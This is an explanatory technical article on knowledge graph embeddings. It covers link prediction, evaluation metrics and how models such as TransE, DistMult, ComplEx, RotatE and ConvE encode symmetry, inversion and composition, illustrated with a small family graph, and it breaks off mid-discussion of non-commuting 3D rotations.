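# Relation inference patterns in knowledge graph embeddings: symmetry, inversion and composition

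## What are relation inference patterns, and what is an embedding asked to do with them?

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation. Each fact is called a triple and written (head entity, relation, tail entity), as in (Paris, capital of, France). Search engines, recommender systems and question-answering systems use graphs with millions of triples, such as Wikidata and its predecessor Freebase. These graphs are missing many facts. *BoxE* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) reports that 71% of people in Freebase have no recorded place of birth, and *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) reports that 75% have no recorded nationality.

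Knowledge graph embeddings are machine-learning models for filling such gaps. A model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and parameters for every relation, and uses them to compute a plausibility score for any triple, whether or not the graph contains it. How well these scores identify missing facts depends a good deal on regularities among the relations. For example, marriage holds in both directions, "parent of" reverses "child of", and a parent's parent is a grandparent. A rule like these, by which some triples follow from others, is called an inference pattern, or pattern for short.

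Suppose a graph covers a family of seven people with eight relations but is missing three true facts. Karl and Ida are the parents of Nora, and Emil and Rosa are the parents of Tom. Nora and Tom are married and have a daughter, Mia. Each pair in the table lists the head entity first, so "Mia–Nora" under "has mother" means that Mia's mother is Nora.

| Relation | Triples in the graph | True but missing |
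|---|---|---|
| married to | Karl–Ida, Ida–Karl, Emil–Rosa, Rosa–Emil, Nora–Tom | Tom–Nora |
| parent of | Karl–Nora, Ida–Nora, Emil–Tom, Rosa–Tom, Nora–Mia, Tom–Mia | |
| child of | Nora–Karl, Nora–Ida, Tom–Emil, Tom–Rosa, Mia–Nora | Mia–Tom |
| grandparent of | Karl–Mia, Ida–Mia, Emil–Mia | Rosa–Mia |
| has mother | Mia–Nora, Nora–Ida, Tom–Rosa | |
| has father | Mia–Tom, Nora–Karl, Tom–Emil | |
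| mother's father | Mia–Karl | |
| father's mother | Mia–Rosa | |

Seven people and eight relations allow 7 × 8 × 7 = 392 possible triples, counting those that link a person to themselves. The graph contains 27 of them. An embedding model scores all 392, and a good one would rank the three missing facts near the top of the 365 that are not in the graph.

### Link prediction, step by step

Link prediction ranks all entities as answers to a triple with one entity missing, such as (Tom, married to, ?). The ranking uses a scoring function, which turns the vectors of a triple into a plausibility score. In many popular models, as Charpenay and Schockaert explain in *Less Is MuRE* (2025), this function has two parts. A transformation gᵣ, specific to the relation r, first moves the head entity's vector **h** to a new point gᵣ(**h**). A comparison function then measures how well that point matches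 the tail entity's vector **t**, usually with either a negative distance, −d(gᵣ(**h**), **t**), so that closer points score higher, or a dot product, gᵣ(**h**) · **t**. In both cases the relation affects the score through gᵣ, which is the same for every pair of entities.

Training adjusts the vectors and the relation parameters until the triples in the graph score higher than false ones. A knowledge graph contains only positive statements, so the false triples, called negatives, have to be generated. The usual method, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Knowledge Graph Embedding*, is to take a triple from the graph, replace its head or tail entity with a random other entity, and treat the result as false if the graph does not contain it. For example, (Karl, parent of, Nora) can become (Mia, parent of, Nora), which is false. But (Karl, grandparent of, Mia) can become (Rosa,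 grandparent of, Mia), which is true but missing from the graph, and training then lowers the score of a fact the model should recover. Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, a set of test graphs drawn from Wikidata, state the open-world assumption that a triple absent from the graph is unseen, not necessarily false. Training with negatives ignores this assumption for lack of a better alternative.

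To evaluate a trained model, researchers hold back some true triples as a test set. Each test triple yields two queries, one with the head entity hidden and one with the tail hidden. For each query, the model scores every entity as a candidate, and researchers record the rank of the correct answer.

Many queries have several correct answers, so the ranking needs a correction. In an example from *Realistic Re-evaluation*, the hidden answer is Edward Scissorhands, and a model ranks another Tim Burton film, Alice in Wonderland, above it.

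Both films are correct, so the model has made no mistake. Filtered ranking therefore removes every other entity already known to be a correct answer from the candidate list. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) reports both filtered and raw rankings. Filtering can remove only known answers, so if a model ranks a true but unrecorded fact first, the evaluation still counts that as an error.

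Two figures summarise the ranks. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the mean of one divided by the correct answer's rank. Hits@k is the share of correct answers in the top k. Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, work out both for three queries. Model A ranks the correct answers 1st, 2nd and 50th:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/50) / 3 = 0.51

Hits@5 = 2/3 = 0.67

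Model B ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th, which gives an MRR of (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.40 and a Hits@5 of 3/3 = 1. Model A is better by MRR and model B by Hits@5. MRR depends mostly on how often the correct answer comes first or second. Hits@5 treats 1st and 5th place the same and, as *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) points out, it also treats a near miss the same as a very distant one. Ties need a convention too, because a model that gave every entity the same score would look perfect if the correct answer took the best place in the tie. Moon and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues, which gives the correct answer the average rank of the tied group.

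### The patterns as rules

A rule has a condition, called the rule body, and a conclusion, called the rule head. In the table below, r(X, Y) stands for the triple (X, r, Y), where X and Y can be any entities, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The definitions come from *ExpressivE* (2022), except that intersection is from Abboud and colleagues and transitivity is from Charpenay and Schockaert.

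| Pattern | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | r(X, Y) ⇒ r(Y, X) | Nora is married to Tom, so Tom is married to Nora |
| Antisymmetry | r(X, Y) ⇒ not r(Y, X) | Karl is a parent of Nora, so Nora is not a parent of Karl |
| Inversion | r₁(X, Y) ⇔ r₂(Y, X) | Tom is a parent of Mia exactly when Mia is a child of Tom |
| Composition | r₁(X, Y) ∧ r₂(Y, Z) ⇒ r₃(X, Z) | Mia's mother is Nora and Nora's father is Karl, so Mia's mother's father is Karl |
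| Transitivity | r(X, Y) ∧ r(Y, Z) ⇒ r(X, Z) | Ida is an ancestor of Nora and Nora of Mia, so Ida is an ancestor of Mia |
| Hierarchy | r₁(X, Y) ⇒ r₂(X, Y) | Mia has Nora as her mother, so Mia is a child of Nora |
| Intersection | r₁(X, Y) ∧ r₂(X, Y) ⇒ r₃(X, Y) | X is a sibling of Y and older than Y, so X is an elder sibling of Y |

Antisymmetry here is what mathematicians call asymmetry, which means that if a triple holds, its reverse never does. A relation can be neither symmetric nor antisymmetric. For example, "admires" is neither, because some admiration is mutual and some is not. The table defines inversion as a two-way implication, but Charpenay and Schockaert use a one-way implication, which is a weaker requirement. In a hierarchy, the implication holds in only one direction. Everyone whose mother is Nora is a child of Nora, but Mia is also a child of Tom, who is not her mother. A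 model that could represent this rule only by making the two relations identical would lose the difference between them.

Composition and transitivity are both closed-path rules, in which the body is a chain of relations leading from X to Y and the head is a single relation from X to Y. Composition is the two-step case, and transitivity is composition with the same relation in all three places. The grandparent rule uses "parent of" twice in its body and a different relation in its head. *ExpressivE* uses the name "general composition" only for rules in which all three relations differ, such as the one for the mother's father. The order of the steps can also matter. Starting from Mia, "has mother" followed by "has father" leads to Karl, while the reverse order leads to Rosa.

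### Support, confidence and exceptions

The family rules follow from the meanings of words. Most rules that a program extracts from a real graph have no such backing. AMIE, a widely used program of this kind, finds rules such as this one:

married to(X, Y) ∧ lives in(X, Z) ⇒ lives in(Y, Z)

Rules such as "spouses live in the same place" often hold, but not always, so each comes with a confidence value (*Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, 2016).

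*Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses "pattern instance" for a case where particular entities satisfy both the rule body and the rule head. The support of a rule is the number of such cases in the graph. AMIE measures support by counting the distinct entity pairs in the rule head, according to *Rule2Text* (2025). Standard confidence is the support divided by the number of cases that satisfy the rule body.

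In the family graph, five triples satisfy the body of the symmetry rule for "married to", and the graph also contains the reverse of four of them. The support is 4 and the confidence is 4/5 = 0.8. For the grandparent rule, four chains of two "parent of" triples end at Mia, and three of the four conclusions are in the graph, so the confidence is 3/4 = 0.75. Both rules hold without exception in this family, and their confidence is below 1 only because the graph is missing one true fact for each.

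*Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a common remedy, the partial completeness assumption, which counts a conclusion as false only if the graph already contains another answer for the same head entity and relation. The graph records no spouse for Tom, so (Tom, married to, Nora) drops out of the count and the confidence of the symmetry rule rises to 4/4 = 1. The assumption is unreliable for relations that can have several answers. If Karl had a second grandchild whom the graph omitted, predicting that grandchild would count as false because the graph already lists Mia.

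In real graphs the confidence values are often modest. Safavi and Koutra ran AMIE on their three Wikidata graphs to find closed-path rules of two or three steps. The average confidence was 0.630 in the smallest graph, 0.556 in the middle one and 0.459 in the largest. One of the rules, with a confidence of 0.709, infers an organisation's country from its founder's citizenship, which can be wrong when the founder has emigrated. Symmetry is also a matter of degree in such data. Safavi and Koutra counted a relation as symmetric if at least half of its entity pairs also appeared in reverse. The relations that met this threshold were "spouse", "sibling", "unmarried partner", "shares border with" and "diplomatic relation". Real exceptions and missing facts both lower a rule's confidence, and it is often impossible to tell from the triples alone which of the two is responsible.

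### Why memorising the graph is not enough

A model could fit its training data perfectly without capturing any patterns. For example, it could be a table with one cell for each of the 392 possible triples in the family graph, with a 1 in the 27 cells for known facts and a 0 everywhere else. This table reproduces the graph exactly, but it gives no reason to prefer (Tom, married to, Nora) to (Tom, married to, Emil). Abboud and colleagues warn that embedding models that can fit any graph, which they call fully expressive, can likewise memorise their training data and still generalise poorly.

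An embedding can do better because it has one set of parameters for "married to" and uses it for every couple. Suppose the only parameters that fit both directions of Karl and Ida's marriage, and of Emil and Rosa's, give the same score when the two entities are swapped. Then (Tom, married to, Nora) gets the same high score as (Nora, married to, Tom), although no training triple has the form (Tom, married to, ?). Designers want relation parameters that fit the known facts and thereby extend the pattern to entities for which half of it is missing. Sharing parameters can also extend a pattern to cases where it fails. This is a real risk because, by Kim and Kim's count, more than half of the composition patterns in three standard benchmarks have ten or fewer instances.

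### The benchmarks and the competition

Most experiments on these questions use one or more of five datasets. The sizes below come from Safavi and Koutra and, for WN18RR, from *OMNIA* (2026).

- WN18 links word senses by 18 relations from WordNet, a lexical database of English.
- WN18RR is WN18 without its inverse relations, which leaves 11 relations, 40,943 entities and 93,003 triples.
- FB15k is a part of Freebase, strong on awards, entertainment and sports, with 14,951 entities, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples.
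- FB15k-237 is FB15k without its inverse relations, with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples.
- YAGO3-10 holds mostly facts about people and places, with 123,182 entities, 37 relations and 1,089,040 triples.

Graph neural networks, which compute an entity's representation from its neighbours in the graph, and methods built on language models are now often more accurate than embeddings, but they need more computing resources. *Scalable GNN-based Knowledge Graph Representation Learning with Efficient Message Passing* (Mai, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists an MRR on FB15k-237 of 0.362 for an embedding model and 0.416 for a graph neural network. The embedding model trained in 31 minutes, while the graph neural network took almost 20 hours and about sixty times the memory. *ReaLM* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reaches 0.467 on the same dataset by fine-tuning a language model on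 codes derived from embeddings. Mai and colleagues still describe embeddings as the default method for web-scale graphs.

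## How do embeddings encode symmetry and inversion?

A relation has the same parameters for every pair of entities, so a pattern encoded in those parameters can extend to new pairs. Kim and Kim sort the popular models into distance-based models, such as TransE and RotatE, and tensor decomposition models, such as DistMult and ComplEx, which multiply the three vectors of a triple together and add up the products. In both families, a few lines of algebra give the condition for symmetry or inversion, which involves only the relation vectors.

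The derivations for the distance-based models assume for now that true triples have a distance of exactly zero. The example uses Nora, Tom and their daughter Mia from the family graph. The missing facts to recover are (Tom, married to, Nora), which follows by symmetry, and (Mia, child of, Tom), which follows by inversion. Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how each model handles these facts. In TransE and DistMult, Nora's vector is (1, 1), Tom's is (1, −1) and Mia's is (−1, 0).

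### TransE: a relation as a shift

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE in 2013. Each relation is a vector **r** that the model adds to the head entity's vector, and for a true triple the sum should land on the tail entity's vector:

f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Bordes and colleagues took the idea partly from hierarchies. In a family tree drawn with each generation on its own level, the step from parent to child is the same downward shift everywhere. They were also motivated by word embeddings, where vectors learned from plain text happened to represent "capital of" as a roughly constant shift between countries and cities.

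For a symmetric relation, both directions must fit:

**x** + **r** = **y** and **y** + **r** = **x**, so **x** + 2**r** = **x**, so **r** = 0

With a zero shift, **x** and **y** are the same point, so an exact fit gives both spouses in every couple the same embedding. In the example, the shift from Nora to Tom is (0, −2) and the shift back is (0, 2). The zero vector minimizes the total squared distance, but leaves a distance of 2 in each direction. The top answer to the query (Tom, married to, ?) is then wrongly Tom himself, at distance 0, while Nora is at distance 2. Every other symmetric relation needs the same zero vector, so the model also can't distinguish a spouse from a sibling.

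Bordes and colleagues presented the zero shift as an advantage because it let TransE represent siblings, which are close together in the tree. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) treats the same result as proof that TransE cannot model symmetry. Which interpretation is right depends on what counts as capturing a pattern.

Antisymmetry is easier, because if **r** is not zero, no pair of entities can fit exactly in both directions. For inversion, **x** + **r₁** = **y** and **y** + **r₂** = **x** give **r₂** = −**r₁**. If "parent of" is (−2, 0), it moves Nora to (−1, 1) and Tom to (−1, −1), each at distance 1 from Mia. "Child of" is then (2, 0), which moves Mia to (1, 0), at distance 1 from both Nora and Tom. The missing fact (Mia, child of, Tom) therefore ties for first place with the known fact (Mia, child of, Nora). The false triple (Mia, parent of, Nora) has a distance of about 4.1.

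### DistMult: a relation as a set of weights

Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, started from a more general model that gives each relation a square matrix of weights **M**. Its score, **h**ᵀ**Mt**, multiplies every coordinate of the head entity by every coordinate of the tail entity, weights the products and adds them up. With vectors of 100 numbers, that takes 10,000 weights per relation. Such models grow quickly: by Bordes and colleagues' count, RESCAL, an earlier model of this kind, needed 87.8 million parameters on FB15k, against 0.81 million for TransE. DistMult keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which leaves 100 weights per relation, as many as TransE has:

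f(h, r, t) = Σₖ hₖ rₖ tₖ

DistMult always gives (h, r, t) and (t, r, h) the same score because the order of multiplication doesn't change a product. This holds for every relation and pair of entities, regardless of how well the model fits the data. A full relation matrix has no such restriction. Swapping the two entities has the same effect as transposing the matrix, so a relation is symmetric if its matrix equals its transpose, and the transpose represents the inverse relation. A diagonal matrix always equals its transpose, so DistMult's use of diagonal matrices reduces the number of parameters but forces every relation to be symmetric.

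In the example, let "married to" be the vector (0, −1). Nora and Tom then score 1 in both directions, and Nora paired with herself scores −1. Let "parent of" be (−1, 0), so that (Nora, parent of, Mia) and (Tom, parent of, Mia) both score 1. "Child of" needs the same vector, (−1, 0), to give the reversed pairs the same scores. DistMult thus recovers both missing facts, but it also gives (Mia, parent of, Nora) a score of 1, so it cannot distinguish parents from children.

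Yang and colleagues noted this limitation, and it appears in trained models. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, plotted the relation vectors that DistMult learned on WN18. The vectors for inverse relations, such as "hypernym" (a more general term) and "hyponym" (a more specific one), lay close together. On test triples for "hypernym", DistMult reached an MRR of 0.791, while their own model, ComplEx, reached 0.953. Both scored 1.000 on the symmetric relation "similar to".

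DistMult's symmetric scoring does more harm when the same entities can appear on both sides of a relation. Training on (Karl, parent of, Nora) raises the score of (Nora, parent of, Karl) equally, so Karl may outrank the correct answer, Mia, in the query (Nora, parent of, ?). Sun and colleagues give nationality as a contrasting case. DistMult scores (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same, but this doesn't favor a wrong answer to (Obama, nationality, ?), because nothing has Obama as its nationality. Most relations in FB15k likewise connect different types of entity, while nearly all entities in WN18 are of one type. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The full matrix had a higher MRR than DistMult on WordNet (0.89 against 0.83) and a lower one on FB15k (0.31 against 0.35).

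An inverse relation can be confused with a matrix inverse. *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (2023) lists the reverse of a DistMult relation as 1/**r**, the vector that undoes multiplication by **r**. This matrix inverse is useful for working backwards along a chain of relations, but in DistMult only **r** itself keeps the score the same when the two entities are swapped.

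### ComplEx: a part that changes sign

ComplEx fixes DistMult's limitation by using complex numbers. A complex number a + b*i* has a real part a and an imaginary part b, where *i*² = −1. Its conjugate, written with a bar, is a − b*i*.

Trouillon and colleagues arrived at the idea by considering a single relation as a table with a row and a column for each entity and a score in each cell. If the table is symmetric, it factors into one real vector per entity and one weight per coordinate, which is DistMult's form. An antisymmetric table, in which the two directions have opposite scores, has no such factorisation in real numbers. It does have one in complex numbers, by a standard result of linear algebra (the spectral theorem for normal matrices). ComplEx uses this factorisation and keeps only the real part, so that scores are ordinary numbers:

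f(h, r, t) = Re(Σₖ rₖ hₖ t̄ₖ)

The bar over the tail entity's coordinate is what makes direction matter. For one coordinate, write the product hₖt̄ₖ as a + b*i* and the relation's coordinate rₖ as p + q*i*. The contribution to the score is the real part of (p + q*i*)(a + b*i*), which is pa − qb. Swapping the two entities turns a + b*i* into its conjugate, a − b*i*, and the contribution becomes pa + qb. The real part of the relation, p, therefore weights something that is the same in both directions, and the imaginary part, q, weights something that changes sign. All three conditions follow:

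- If **r** is real, every q is zero and the relation is symmetric.
- If **r** is purely imaginary, every p is zero and the reversed triple gets the opposite score.
- If two relations are conjugates, **r₂** = **r̄₁**, their q's have opposite signs, which cancels the effect of the swap, so **r₂** is the inverse of **r₁**.

*Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* (2018) uses the conjugate condition to build known inverse pairs into training.

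In the example, Nora and Tom stay where they were, and Mia is at (*i*, 0). "Married to" can stay at (0, −1), as in DistMult. With "parent of" at (*i*, 0), (Nora, parent of, Mia) and (Tom, parent of, Mia) each score *i* × 1 × (−*i*) = 1, while (Mia, parent of, Nora) scores *i* × *i* × 1 = −1. "Child of" is the conjugate, (−*i*, 0), and gives Mia a score of 1 with each parent. ComplEx therefore recovers both missing facts and rejects the reversed one.

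A purely imaginary vector has a drawback for relations that hold between few pairs. Neither Karl nor Emil is the other's parent, so the "parent of" triples in both directions should score low. But their scores are equal and opposite, so they cannot both be negative, and the best compromise is a score of 0 for each. Trouillon and colleagues turn scores into probabilities with the logistic function, under which a score of 0 means 50%. Both probabilities can fall below 50% only if the vector has a real part. Training therefore favors giving "parent of" some real part, even though only a purely imaginary vector guarantees antisymmetry for all possible entity vectors.

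A table of who is married to whom is hard to compress. If n people are all in couples, the table has one positive cell in every row and column, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is n. Trouillon and colleagues point out that ComplEx can still give every cell the right sign with six complex coordinates for any n.

Complex numbers are one of several ways to break the symmetry. Xiao and Cao (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Completion by Intermediate Variables Regularization*, write the whole family of models in one general form, in which each vector is split into parts and a fixed table of weights sets which parts multiply which. DistMult has one part, and ComplEx has two, the real and the imaginary. They show that the number of parts and the weights determine whether a model can learn symmetry, antisymmetry and inversion. SimplE, another two-part model, scores a triple as Σₖ(h₁ₖ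 r₁ₖ t₂ₖ + h₂ₖ r₂ₖ t₁ₖ), where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the parts. Swapping the entities has the same effect on the score as swapping the two parts of the relation, so swapping the parts gives the inverse relation. A relation is symmetric if its parts are equal and antisymmetric if one is the negative of the other.

### RotatE: a relation as a rotation

Sun and colleagues designed RotatE because no earlier model in their comparison could handle symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and composition together. They started from Euler's identity, e^(*i*θ) = cos θ + *i* sin θ, which implies that multiplying by a complex number of length 1 turns a point around the origin by the angle θ. In RotatE every coordinate of a relation is such a number:

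f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** ∘ **r** − **t**‖, with |rₖ| = 1 for every k

The symbol ∘ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Symmetry requires **x** ∘ **r** = **y** and **y** ∘ **r** = **x**, so **x** ∘ **r** ∘ **r** = **x**. In every coordinate where **x** is not zero, rₖ² = 1, so rₖ is 1 or −1, an angle of 0° or 180°. A half-turn leads from Nora to Tom, and a second leads back. If some coordinate has any other angle, two turns do not return to the start, and the relation is antisymmetric. For inversion, **r₂** must undo **r₁**, so **r₂** = **r̄₁**, which reverses every angle.

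*Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Cai, 2019) uses group theory, the mathematics of reversible operations, to explain how RotatE differs from TransE. A symmetric relation corresponds to an operation that is its own inverse, and two inverse relations correspond to operations that undo each other. TransE represents relations as shifts, and only the zero shift is its own inverse. RotatE uses rotations, and 2ᵈ rotations in d coordinates are their own inverses, since each angle can be 0° or 180°. RotatE can therefore give spouses different embeddings and represent "married to" and "sibling" with different vectors.

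In RotatE, with the same entity vectors as in ComplEx, let "married to" be (1, −1), which rotates the first coordinate by 0° and the second by 180°. It takes Nora (1, 1) exactly to Tom (1, −1), and Tom exactly to Nora. Let "parent of" be (*i*, 1), a quarter-turn in the first coordinate. It takes Nora to (*i*, 1) and Tom to (*i*, −1), each at distance 1 from Mia at (*i*, 0). "Child of" is (−*i*, 1), which takes Mia to (1, 0), at distance 1 from both parents. RotatE therefore ranks both missing facts first, although one ties with a known fact. The false triple (Mia, parent of, Nora) has a distance of about 2.2.

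Sun and colleagues checked whether trained vectors meet these conditions. In a model with 500 coordinates trained on WN18, the angles of "similar to" were all 0° or 180°, while those of "hypernym" showed no such pattern. The angles of "hypernym" and "hyponym", added coordinate by coordinate, came to 0° or 360°, as inversion requires. RotatE can also approximate TransE arbitrarily closely, because a small rotation on a very large circle is almost a straight shift. Sun and colleagues prove that TransE's distance is the limit of RotatE's as the circle grows and the angles shrink.

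### How much depends on an exact fit

The conditions for symmetry and inversion are sufficient even when the triples don't fit exactly. If **r₂** = −**r₁** in TransE, the gap for (y, r₂, x) has the same length as the gap for (x, r₁, y) but points in the opposite direction, so the two triples get the same score even when both fit badly. Sun and colleagues derive the same equality for RotatE. An exact fit is needed for the converse, that no other relation vectors would work.

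Antisymmetry is harder to guarantee, because a nonzero **r** is not enough. Suppose TransE accepts every triple with a distance below some margin m. If it accepts both directions of a pair, the gaps **x** + **r** − **y** and **y** + **r** − **x** are each shorter than m. They add up to 2**r**, so **r** must also be shorter than m. TransE therefore cannot accept both directions if **r** is at least as long as m, but it can if **r** is shorter.

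A useful model could not fit the family graph exactly either. Nora and Tom are both parents of Mia, and a given shift reaches Mia from only one point, so an exact fit would give Nora and Tom the same vector. Their four parents would then share a vector too, and Rosa would fit as Karl's wife just as well as Ida does. RotatE has the same problem, because a given rotation reaches Mia from only one point. This is why both models left a distance of 1 between the parents' shifted or rotated vectors and Mia in the example. *PairRE* (Chao, He and colleagues, 2020) identifies relations with several correct answers as a difficulty that RotatE did not solve.

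An exact fit also turns one-way rules into two-way ones. If Mia's mother is Nora, then Nora is a parent of Mia, but the reverse doesn't always hold, since Tom is a parent of Mia and not her mother. For TransE to fit the valid rule exactly, the vector for "has mother" must be the negative of the vector for "parent of", and Tom then also fits as Mia's mother.

### ConvE and other neural scorers

Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, wanted a model that could learn richer features without longer vectors. Their model, ConvE, scores a triple in five steps:

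1. It rearranges the head entity's vector and the relation's vector into two rectangular grids and stacks them.
2. It slides small filters over the stack, as an image-recognition network does over a picture.
3. It replaces every negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU.
4. It flattens the results into one long list, multiplies that by a matrix to get a vector of the original length, and applies ReLU again.
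5. It takes the dot product of this vector with the tail entity's vector.

The design saves parameters. On FB15k-237, ConvE reached an MRR of 0.26 with 0.23 million parameters, while DistMult reached 0.23 with 1.89 million.

If N(**h**, **r**) is the vector that step 4 outputs, the score is N(**h**, **r**) · **t**. Reversing the triple sends a different entity through the network, and symmetry requires N(**x**, **r**) · **y** = N(**y**, **r**) · **x**. In TransE or RotatE, one can move **r** to the other side of the equation and cancel the entities. Here, ReLU discards information, so the step cannot be undone, and the filters and matrix shared by all relations remain in the equation.

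No useful relation vector can satisfy this equation for all entity vectors. If the coordinates of **x** are all positive, N(**y**, **r**) · **x** is never negative, whatever **y** is, because ReLU leaves no negative numbers in N(**y**, **r**). Under symmetry this product equals N(**x**, **r**) · **y**, which changes sign when −**y** replaces **y**, so it must be zero for every **y**. Since **x** has only positive coordinates, N(**y**, **r**) must then be zero as well, and the relation would give every triple a score of 0. A trained ConvE can still give both directions of actual marriages high scores, but that depends on the particular entity vectors and the shared weights as well as on **r**.

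Sun and colleagues left ConvE out of their comparison of patterns because they considered it a "black box", and Chao and colleagues describe neural models in general the same way. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) adds that the role of convolution is hard to interpret because little is known about what a single coordinate of an entity vector means. It presents a simpler network, HypER, which outperforms ConvE without rearranging vectors into grids, so the two-dimensional layout was probably not essential. For inversion, a neural model can learn a separate vector for the reverse direction by training on reciprocal relations, which are extra relations that express the same facts with the entities swapped.

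The table gives the condition for each pattern and the assumption under which it is the only possible one.

| Model | Symmetry | Antisymmetry | Inversion | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | **r** = 0 | **r** ≠ 0 | **r₂** = −**r₁** | True triples fit exactly |
| DistMult | Always | Never | **r₂** = **r₁**, so the two relations are indistinguishable | Reversed triples must score equally for all possible entity vectors |
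| ComplEx | **r** is real | **r** is purely imaginary | **r₂** = **r̄₁** | Reversed triples must score equally (for antisymmetry, oppositely) for all possible entity vectors |
| RotatE | Every angle is 0° or 180° | At least one other angle | Every angle reversed | True triples fit exactly and no entity coordinate is zero |
| ConvE | No condition on **r** alone | No condition on **r** alone | No condition on the relation vectors alone | Does not apply |

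## How do embeddings encode composition, and why is it harder?

Symmetry and inversion relate a triple to its reverse, whereas composition involves up to three relations and an intermediate entity that does not appear in the conclusion. If Mia's mother is Nora and Nora's father is Karl, the parameters for "mother's father" must map Mia directly to Karl. According to *Neural Structural Reasoner* (2026), nearly every relation in the benchmark graphs takes part in some composition.

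### The algebra of a chain

Distance-based models handle a chain by applying one transformation after another. In TransE, if both triples in the rule body fit exactly, then:

**x** + **r₁** = **y** and **y** + **r₂** = **z**, so **x** + (**r₁** + **r₂**) = **z**

The intermediate entity **y** cancels out, so the composed relation fits if **r₃** = **r₁** + **r₂**. In RotatE, the same substitution gives **z** = **x** ∘ **r₁** ∘ **r₂**, so **r₃** = **r₁** ∘ **r₂**. Multiplying two complex numbers of length 1 adds their angles, so each angle of **r₃** equals the sum of the corresponding angles of **r₁** and **r₂**, up to a full turn.

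If each relation is a matrix that maps the head entity's vector to the tail entity's, then **y** = **M₁x** and **z** = **M₂y** give **z** = **M₂M₁x**, so the composed relation has the matrix **M₃** = **M₂M₁**. **M₁** is on the right because it acts on **x** first. RotatE is a special case, which Tang, Huang and colleagues (2019) write as a set of 2×2 rotation matrices, one for each complex coordinate, in *Orthogonal Relation Transforms with Graph Context Modeling for Knowledge Graph Embedding*.

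In TransE, if one instance of the pattern fits exactly, then **r₃** = **r₁** + **r₂**, and the rule applies to every chain in the graph. One exact instance also fixes the rule in RotatE, provided no entity coordinate is zero. Full matrices are less constrained. Kim and Kim show that with d×d matrices, **M₂M₁** must equal **M₃** only if the two agree on d linearly independent starting entities, or d + 1 if relations can also shift vectors.

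Sun and colleagues give an example of relation angles adding up in a RotatE model with 1,000 coordinates, trained on FB15k-237. One relation leads from an award category to its winners, and a second from a person to the works that earned them a nomination. A third leads directly from the category to nominated works, and its angles are the sums of the other two relations' angles, ignoring full turns.

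This worked example uses the family graph with new vectors that fit every "has mother" and "has father" triple exactly. In TransE, "has mother" can be (1, 2) and "has father" can be (−1, 2). RotatE needs only one coordinate. Everyone is on a circle of radius 1, and the two relations can be rotations by 30° and 80°. The last column uses rotations in three dimensions.

| Person | TransE | RotatE | 3D rotations |
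|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | (0, 0) | 0° | (1, 2, 3) |
| Nora, Mia's mother | (1, 2) | 30° | (−2, 1, 3) |
| Tom, Mia's father | (−1, 2) | 80° | (1, −3, 2) |
| Ida, Nora's mother | (2, 4) | 60° | (−1, −2, 3) |
| Karl, Nora's father | (0, 4) | 110° | (−2, −3, 1) |
| Rosa, Tom's mother | (0, 4) | 110° | (3, 1, 2) |
| Emil, Tom's father | (−2, 4) | 160° | (1, −2, −3) |

TransE represents "mother's father" as (1, 2) + (−1, 2) = (0, 4), which leads from Mia to Karl. RotatE represents it as 30° + 80° = 110°, which also leads to Karl. But both models place Rosa at the same point as Karl.

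### The order of the steps

Karl and Rosa coincide because the order of addition doesn't matter. "Father's mother" is (−1, 2) + (1, 2), which is again (0, 4), and 80° + 30° is again 110°. Both models therefore give Mia's grandmother Rosa the same score as Karl in the query (Mia, mother's father, ?). Longer vectors do not help, because order doesn't matter in any coordinate.

Yang, Sha and Hong (2020), in *NagE*, approach the problem through group theory. They ask what a set of relation transformations needs in order to accommodate any possible graph, and arrive at five requirements:

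- Closure: two transformations in a row amount to another one in the set.
- Identity: one transformation leaves every entity where it is.
- Inverse: every transformation has another that undoes it.
- Associativity: in a longer chain, it does not matter which neighbouring steps one combines first. A brother of a grandmother and an uncle of a father are both great-uncles.
- Non-commutativity: the order of two steps can affect the result.

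The first four define a group. The shifts in TransE and the rotations in RotatE both form Abelian groups, in which order never matters. Cai proves that RotatE can represent any finite Abelian group, but training cannot make the result of composing its relations depend on their order.

Using reflections is one way to model compositions in which order matters. *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph* (2019) introduces DihEdral, which represents relations as symmetries of a regular polygon, including both rotations and reflections. Its example uses "parent of" and "spouse of". A parent of someone's spouse is a parent-in-law, while a spouse of someone's parent is usually the other parent. Because rotations of the polygon commute, at least one of the two relations has to involve a reflection. Yang, Sha and Hong object that gradient-based training works best when parameters can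 change by small amounts, which a polygon's finite set of symmetries doesn't allow.

Rotations in three dimensions vary smoothly and generally don't commute. In the last column of the table, "has mother" is a quarter-turn around the third axis, which takes (a, b, c) to (−b, a, c). "Has father" is a quarter-turn around the first axis, which takes (a, b, c) to (a, −c, b). The two orders now give different results:

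Mother's father: (a, b, c) → (−b, a, c) → (−b, −c, a)

Father's mother: (a, b, c) → (a, −c, b) → (c, a, b)

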